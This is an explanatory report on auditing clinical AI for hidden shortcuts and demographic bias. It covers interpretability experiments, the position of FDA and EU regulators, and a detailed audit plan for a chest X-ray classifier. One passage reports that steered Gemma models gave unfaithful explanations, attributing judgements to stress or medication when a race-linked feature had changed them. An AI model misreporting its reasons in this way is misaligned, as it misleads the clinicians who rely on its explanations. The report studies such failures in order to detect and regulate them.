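An auditor with access to a model's activations can change the patient's apparent race or sex without editing the note. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues did this with OLMo-7B-Instruct, an open language model, in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025). When they asked the model to invent patients with multiple sclerosis, 94% were women, compared with about 76% of real patients. They then copied the activation for "Male" from the sentence "The patient is Male" into the request, at the name of the disease.

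Patching one middle layer made every invented patient male, but only when the researchers doubled the activation's strength. Race was harder to change. It seemed to depend on both early and middle layers, and patching several neighbouring layers together worked better than patching one.

The researchers also used patching to test a clinical decision. They took the hospital records of 1,000 women with anxiety, replaced the words that revealed their sex, and asked OLMo whether each patient was at risk of depression. OLMo classified patients as at risk more often after a "female" patch than after a "male" one, by an average of 3.5 percentage points across four wordings of the question. The difference between "Black" and "white" patches was 8.25 points. When the researchers wrote the attribute into the prompt instead, the differences were 3.6 points for sex and 4.3 for race.

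The close agreement for sex suggests that the patch had much the same effect as the word. For race, the patch may have overstated the effect, since it was also at double strength, or it may have revealed a bias that does not appear when race is explicit. The result for race also varied so much between wordings that the gap could be due to chance.

Ahsan and Wallace later looked for race among the features of sparse autoencoders for two Gemma 2 models. They trained a probe on hospital discharge notes, only 4.3% of which mentioned race, and picked the feature that best predicted that a patient was Black. It responded to the words "African American", but also to mentions of cocaine use, gunshot wounds and imprisonment.

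They then strengthened this feature while the models read 500 hospital records and judged whether each patient might become belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Strengthening a feature for white patients changed that share by −1 and +9 points, respectively. They also asked the models to state each patient's race and explain their judgement. With the first feature strengthened, the models usually described the patients as Black, but none of their explanations gave race as a reason.

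The increases probably exaggerate the effect of race. The researchers chose how much to strengthen the feature partly by how many "yes" answers this produced on a separate set of records. The feature also responds to violence and drugs, so strengthening it may have directly made the patient seem more violent, although the researchers describe the experiment as changing only race. A generator that adds a scanner mark along with an effusion has the same problem. Repeating the test with the word "Black" in the record would help separate the effect of race from this direct effect.

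The explanations are unfaithful either way, because they attributed the judgement to details such as stress or medication that were already in the record before the push. A clinician reading them would have had no reason to suspect that anything else had changed the answer.

Ahsan and Wallace also tried switching the feature off to reduce bias. Before the change, 88% of the patients were Black when the smaller model invented patients with cocaine abuse. An instruction to avoid stereotypes reduced this to 64%, and switching off the feature reduced it to 46%. The method worked less well when the models made decisions from realistic patient notes, and the researchers leave open whether it would do better there than a carefully worded prompt.

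## What these tests can prove to a regulator

A regulator decides whether a clinical AI model is safe and effective enough for patients, mostly from evidence that the manufacturer supplies. Regulators in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom ask how well the model performs, for which patients, and what its users need to know. They also ask for a description of how it works, but none of them routinely asks for an experiment showing which information in an X-ray or clinical note changed the output.

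### What the FDA recommends

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes the decision. The most relevant document is its January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. The FDA put the final version on its second-tier priority list for fiscal 2026 but did not finish it. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the agency made it a top priority for the next 12 months. Even the final version will not be binding, because "should" in FDA guidance marks a recommendation.

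The FDA warns that a model may learn a shortcut if one instrument took all the images of diseased patients, or if a ruler appears in the photographs of melanomas. If the test data contain the same cue, the error is hard to notice. The FDA therefore recommends test data from hospitals that did not contribute to development, and suggests that at least three geographically diverse American sites may be appropriate. It also wants results broken down by sex, age, race, ethnicity, site and equipment, under an analysis plan that the manufacturer fixes in advance.

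These measures would expose many shortcuts. If only one make of scanner prints a mark, a model that relies on the mark will call every film from that scanner positive, and the breakdown by equipment will show it. But the measures can miss a cue that nobody recorded. The subgroups can also be small, because the FDA expects enough patients for a statistical test only when the manufacturer makes a specific claim about a subgroup. If a subgroup has 20 effusions and the device finds 18, its true sensitivity could plausibly be from 68% to 99%.

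The FDA's draft also recommends describing the model in enough detail for a competent practitioner to build an equivalent one, including its architecture, inputs and training method. This helps a reviewer spot likely weaknesses, but a network that relies on a scanner mark can have the same architecture as one that relies on visible fluid.

Two other FDA recommendations come closer to testing whether a model uses the clinical information it encodes. The first is to check, where the risk justifies it, how foreseeable changes in the input affect the model's performance. The second applies to questionnaire-like devices that measure something poorly defined, for which the FDA may want evidence of construct validity, meaning that the device measures what it is supposed to measure. An image classifier that responds to a chest drain instead of a collapsed lung similarly fails to measure what it should,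 but the FDA does not extend this recommendation to image classifiers.

The FDA accepts that heat maps and other explanations can make a model more transparent, but warns that they can seriously mislead users. It recommends that manufacturers validate these explanations with their intended users. It also acknowledges that fully explaining a deep network may not be feasible, and cautions that telling users about a significant risk may not be enough to control it.

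A manufacturer can submit a test of information use in the risk management file that the FDA recommends. The file lists possible hazards and shows how the manufacturer controls them, and reliance on a shortcut is such a hazard. For AI devices, the agency points to AAMI CR34971, a recognised standard that applies general risk management for medical devices to machine learning. The standard covers the process of managing risk but does not provide a protocol or a pass mark for a swap test or an erasure.

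### Europe, the United Kingdom and generative AI

Basu and colleagues say the European Union's AI Act requires enough transparency for users to detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". The phrase comes from the Act's article on human oversight, which concerns the people who monitor a high-risk system in use. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, a medical AI device is high-risk if the Medical Device Regulation requires an independent body to assess it. Manufacturers must then describe the system's general logic in their technical documentation, and give users its accuracy, its known limitations and, where applicable, information that helps explain its output. They can combine this paperwork with the file the Medical Device Regulation already requires.

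The European rules therefore address somewhat more directly how a model reaches its output. But a manufacturer could accurately describe a model's general logic without running an experiment or knowing that the model relies on a scanner mark. Under the Act, these duties were originally due to apply to medical devices from August 2027. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them by up to a year, so manufacturers need to check which date is in force.

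The United Kingdom regulates AI devices under its general medical device regulations, which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces. In 2024, the MHRA, the FDA and Health Canada published joint transparency principles, which say that manufacturers should communicate a model's logic when that information is available. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that in October 2026 American and British officials were still discussing how to adapt their frameworks to generative AI.

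That work matters for the vision-language models and chatbots that researchers have audited most. According to MedTech Dive, no medical device on the market in September 2026 used generative AI in a regulated way. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper seeking views on how to assess such devices. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating genAI devices* quotes the agency as considering a "competency-based approach", loosely inspired by how clinicians earn credentials. AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices* adds that the approach would combine benchmark tests with clinical confirmation.

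In an exam designed for doctors, examiners can usually assume that a radiologist who answers a question about a film has looked at it. That assumption may not hold for a model, because models such as o3 can answer many image questions from the text alone. If the FDA adopts this approach, the benchmark stage would be a natural place to require image swaps and a control that receives only the text.

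### What each kind of test can support

The table compares the tests as evidence for a regulator. A false positive here is a result that suggests the model uses the named information when it does not, and a false negative is the reverse.

| Test | Claim it can support | Access needed | Ground truth | Main false positive | Main false negative | Readiness as a standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
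| Heat map (attribution) | This region deserves a closer look | Usually weights | Planted cues, experts' outlines | Highlights a cue that the model ignores | Misses a cue that is absent or spread over the image | Useful for screening only |
| Hiding part of an image (input ablation) | The answer depends on something in that region | Outputs | Experts' boxes, control regions of equal size | Model reacts to the black patch | Evidence remains elsewhere in the image | Fairly close; needs agreed regions and fillings |
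| Concept erasure (activation ablation) | The model does worse without this linear signal | Weights | Labels for the concept, refitted probes | Erasure damages a correlated signal | A copy survives elsewhere or in nonlinear form | Research method |
| Swapping real images (counterfactual) | The answer follows the finding or something that accompanies it | Outputs | Labels of the replacement images | View, drains or scanner change with the label | Poor image reading looks like non-use | Close, if images match on known cues |
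| Editing or generating a patient (counterfactual) | The answer depends on the edited detail | Outputs, plus weights for some generators | The known edit, or an independent check of the image | The edit changes something else too | The edit is too weak or unrealistic | Close for simple edits, not for generated disease |
| Shortcut testing | Models from this training procedure are less fair when they encode more about a group | Retraining | Patients' recorded attributes | Retraining changes fairness for another reason | Too few models, or too little variation between them | For developers only |

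An outside laboratory can run tests that need only a model's outputs without having the manufacturer's weights or training data. These tests also resemble the performance tests that regulators already review. Erasure tests, by contrast, involve choices that can change the result, such as the layer, the eraser and the control. For example, the erasers LEACE and SAL gave very different estimates of how much one language model depended on part of speech. A regulator would have to specify these choices before comparing two manufacturers' results.

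Requiring several tests to agree can reduce false positives, though it has limits. The *SHORTKIT-ML* framework includes 20 methods for detecting shortcuts, and its developers benchmarked the 13 that work on embeddings alone. The others need gradients or intermediate activations, examples of a concept, or an extra trained model. On artificial embeddings with no shortcut, three of the methods reported one every time. The false positives disappeared when the developers required agreement between at least seven of the 12 methods they could run on these data.

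The seven-vote rule is less demanding than it sounds. Four of the 12 methods never flagged anything in the artificial data, even a strong shortcut. If the three unreliable methods always flag a shortcut, only four of the remaining five need to agree. The rule also missed the weakest planted shortcut, which received only five votes. The framework defines a shortcut as information about a patient's group that remains in the embeddings after allowing for the diagnosis. This definition mainly concerns what a model encodes, so even unanimous agreement would not prove that a finished classifier uses the information.

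### The dispute over explanations

Researchers disagree about whether regulators should ask for explanations at all. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in 2021 that current explanation methods offer "false hope" in healthcare. As Basu and colleagues summarise the argument, an explanation produced after the fact does not reliably show when a model is wrong. On this view, thorough validation is the better protection. Similarly, doctors prescribe some drugs without fully understanding how they work, because trials have shown that the drugs help.

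Validation covers only the hospitals and patients in the test, and a scanner mark, unlike a drug's chemistry, may change when a patient changes hospital. Defenders of validation can reply that this is a reason to test at more sites and in more subgroups, which measures the harm directly. Oakden-Rayner's own study used subgroup testing to find the performance gap between pneumothorax cases with and without a chest drain, and it did not need to explain the network. However, a radiologist first had to notice the drains among the model's mistakes.

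Rudin concluded instead in 2019 that, for high-stakes decisions, developers should build models that people can understand directly rather than explain opaque ones afterwards. An explanation that matched an opaque model perfectly would be equivalent to the model, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. This argument is strongest for a risk score based on ten entries in a patient's record, because a clinician can inspect every entry and its weight.

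It is harder to apply to images, whose raw inputs are pixels. A developer has to convert the pixels into named concepts first, and a concept's score may not measure what its name describes. Those who agree with Rudin can answer that visible faults are at least easier to find. CLEAR's developers, for example, discovered from its weights that the model relied on signs of atelectasis.

Basu and colleagues set a higher standard. They argue that regulators increasingly require interpretability on the assumption that it helps people correct errors, and that someone should test whether it does. In their own experiments, even the best steering method left most of the missed hazards uncorrected.

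The FDA draft recommends clear information for users but does not require an interpretable model, and a hospital could detect many of the "dysfunctions" mentioned in the AI Act by monitoring error rates. Steering a model while it runs is only one way to correct an error. Paul Yi and collaborators, for example, covered the printed labels that their heat maps had highlighted and trained a new network. An audit that finds a shortcut can be useful even if nobody can fix the running model, because the regulator can refuse authorisation or the developer can collect better data.

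Their demand is much more reasonable when a manufacturer presents an explanation as a safety feature. If the safety case relies on heat maps to help clinicians notice mistakes, the manufacturer should show that the heat maps do so. It could use a reader study, the design the FDA already favours for imaging aids, which compares clinicians' performance with and without the device. The study should include cases where the model is wrong, since heat maps did little to protect clinicians from biased models in the University of Michigan's experiment.

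None of these positions rules out a test that changes the input, such as swapping or editing a film. Such a test produces ordinary performance data on cases the auditor has chosen to separate the disease from a suspected cue. It doesn't require an interpretable model or trust in a heat map, but the auditor has to suspect the cue first.

### An audit plan for a chest X-ray device

Suppose a manufacturer wants to sell a device that reads a chest film and answers "effusion" or "no effusion". At one of the training hospitals, films of patients with an effusion often carried a printed mark. The manufacturer makes two claims:

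1. Adding the mark changes the device's answer on fewer than 3% of films, both for patients with an effusion and for patients without one.
2. The device can distinguish patients with an effusion from patients without one when their films match on the mark and other known cues.

Both claims are necessary. A program that always answers "no" would satisfy the first perfectly, since no mark could change its answer.

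To test the first claim, an independent laboratory collects unmarked films from at least three hospitals that did not contribute to training, with one film per patient. It pastes the mark where the scanner would print it, leaving every other pixel unchanged, and runs the device on both versions. If a patient has an effusion and the mark changes the result from "no effusion" to "effusion", the device would miss that patient only because the mark was absent. If the patient has no effusion, the same change is a false alarm caused by the mark.

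Clinicians should set the limit, here 3%, by considering the harm. In a hospital that images 1,000 patients with an effusion each year, a 3% limit would allow the mark to determine the device's answer for up to 30 of them. The laboratory also records how much the device's score changes, because a mark can shift every score without pushing many across the threshold.

To test the second claim, the laboratory forms pairs of films from different patients, one with an effusion and one without. The two films have the same mark status, scanner, view, and tubes or drains, and the patients are of similar age. The result is the share of pairs that the device gets the right way round, minus the share that it reverses. If sensitivity and specificity are both 90% and errors within a pair are independent, the calculation is

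0.9 × 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.80

This equals sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is also the swap premium. A model that decided only by the mark would give both films in every pair the same answer and score zero. The device passes if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is above 0.70.

The laboratory writes all this down, including the rule for passing, before it sees any results. Lotfinia and colleagues similarly fixed their rule for classifying the models before they ran the opposite-label swap. If the device rejects an edited film or gives no answer for it, the laboratory counts this as a changed answer. Otherwise, a device could improve its result by declining the difficult films. The FDA recommends the same kind of worst-case analysis for software that discards low-quality images.

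### Controls for the audit

The audit also needs models and edits whose results the laboratory can predict.

| Control | Adding the mark | Matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Same network, trained with the mark on 90% of films with an effusion and 10% of others | Must fail | Should do worse than the device |
| Same network, trained with the mark on a random half of all films | Should pass | Should pass if the network reads effusions well |
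| Program that always answers "no" | Passes | Must fail, with a score of zero |
| Device itself, with a neutral patch in place of the mark | Should change few answers | Not applicable |
| Device itself, with the film saved again but not edited | Should change no answers | Not applicable |

The deliberately biased network is the most important positive control. If it passes the first test, a pass by the device means little, because the edit may not reproduce the cue properly. A second biased network, trained with the mark on 60% of films with an effusion and 40% of others, would show whether the audit can detect weaker reliance on the mark. The manufacturer must train these networks because it has the code and data, but the laboratory can test them without knowing which is which.

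The neutral patch helps to interpret a failure. If a neutral patch in the margin changes as many answers as the mark does, the device is fragile but has not necessarily learned to use the mark. Resaving the film without editing it checks whether the laboratory's software alters the image.

### How many films the audit needs

A flip rate near 50% takes many cases to estimate precisely. Even with 1,249 answers, the 95% confidence interval for MedGemma's 53.5% flip rate in the opposite-label swap ran from 50.8% to 56.3%.

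In this audit, the auditor expects few answers to change and only needs to show that the true rate of change is below 3%. With 600 films in each group, the device passes the first test if no more than 9 answers change in either group. Nine changes are 1.5% of the films, and the 95% confidence interval extends to about 2.8%. With ten changes, it extends to just above 3%. The table shows how often a device would pass in one group.

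| True rate of changed answers | Chance of passing with 600 films |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | over 99% |
| 1% | 92% |
| 2% | 24% |
| 3% | 1.4% |

A device with a true rate of 2% satisfies the manufacturer's claim but would usually fail, because 600 films are too few to reliably distinguish 2% from 3%. A device with a true rate of 1% in both groups has an 85% chance (0.92 × 0.92) of passing in both. Testing the groups separately requires more films but prevents a low rate in one group from offsetting a high rate in the other. If the laboratory combined 300 films from each group and again allowed 9 changes, all 9 could occur in patients with an effusion, and the true rate among such patients could be as high as 5.6%.

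For the matched pairs, a device with a true score of 0.80 would have a standard error of

√[(0.81 + 0.01 − 0.80²) / n] = √(0.18 / n)

where n is the number of pairs. With 250 pairs, the standard error is 0.027 and the confidence interval extends about 0.05 in each direction. The device would then have a better than 90% chance of showing that its score is above 0.70.

Passing shows that this mark rarely changes the device's answers, and that the device can detect effusions when neither the mark nor the other matched cues can help. The device may still use an unmatched cue, such as a difference in image processing. Before the audit, the manufacturer can look for other possible cues by inspecting heat maps and mistakes on separate films. Each one found needs to be tested with its own edit or added to the matching rules.

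### Repeating the audit after an update

Retraining can change which cues a model uses, even if its overall accuracy stays the same. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (final version, August 2025) covers plans in which a manufacturer describes future changes in advance. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission each time. The manufacturer could include the audit in the plan and release an update only if the new version passes.

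The laboratory should keep the films secret and replace them regularly, because a developer who learns which films a device failed on can adjust the next version to pass on those films without removing the shortcut. The plan must also limit repeat attempts. A device whose true rate is 3% in one group has a 1.4% chance of passing that group's test in a single attempt, but about a 13% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts, even if each attempt uses fresh films.

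A good device will sometimes fail by chance, so the plan could allow one repeat test with 1,200 new films in each group and no more than 24 changed answers in either. A device with a true rate of changed answers of 1% would pass more than 99% of the time. If the true rate were 3% in a group, the device would have less than a 2.5% chance of meeting the limit in that group. If the update fails again, the manufacturer keeps the previous version in use and investigates the cause.
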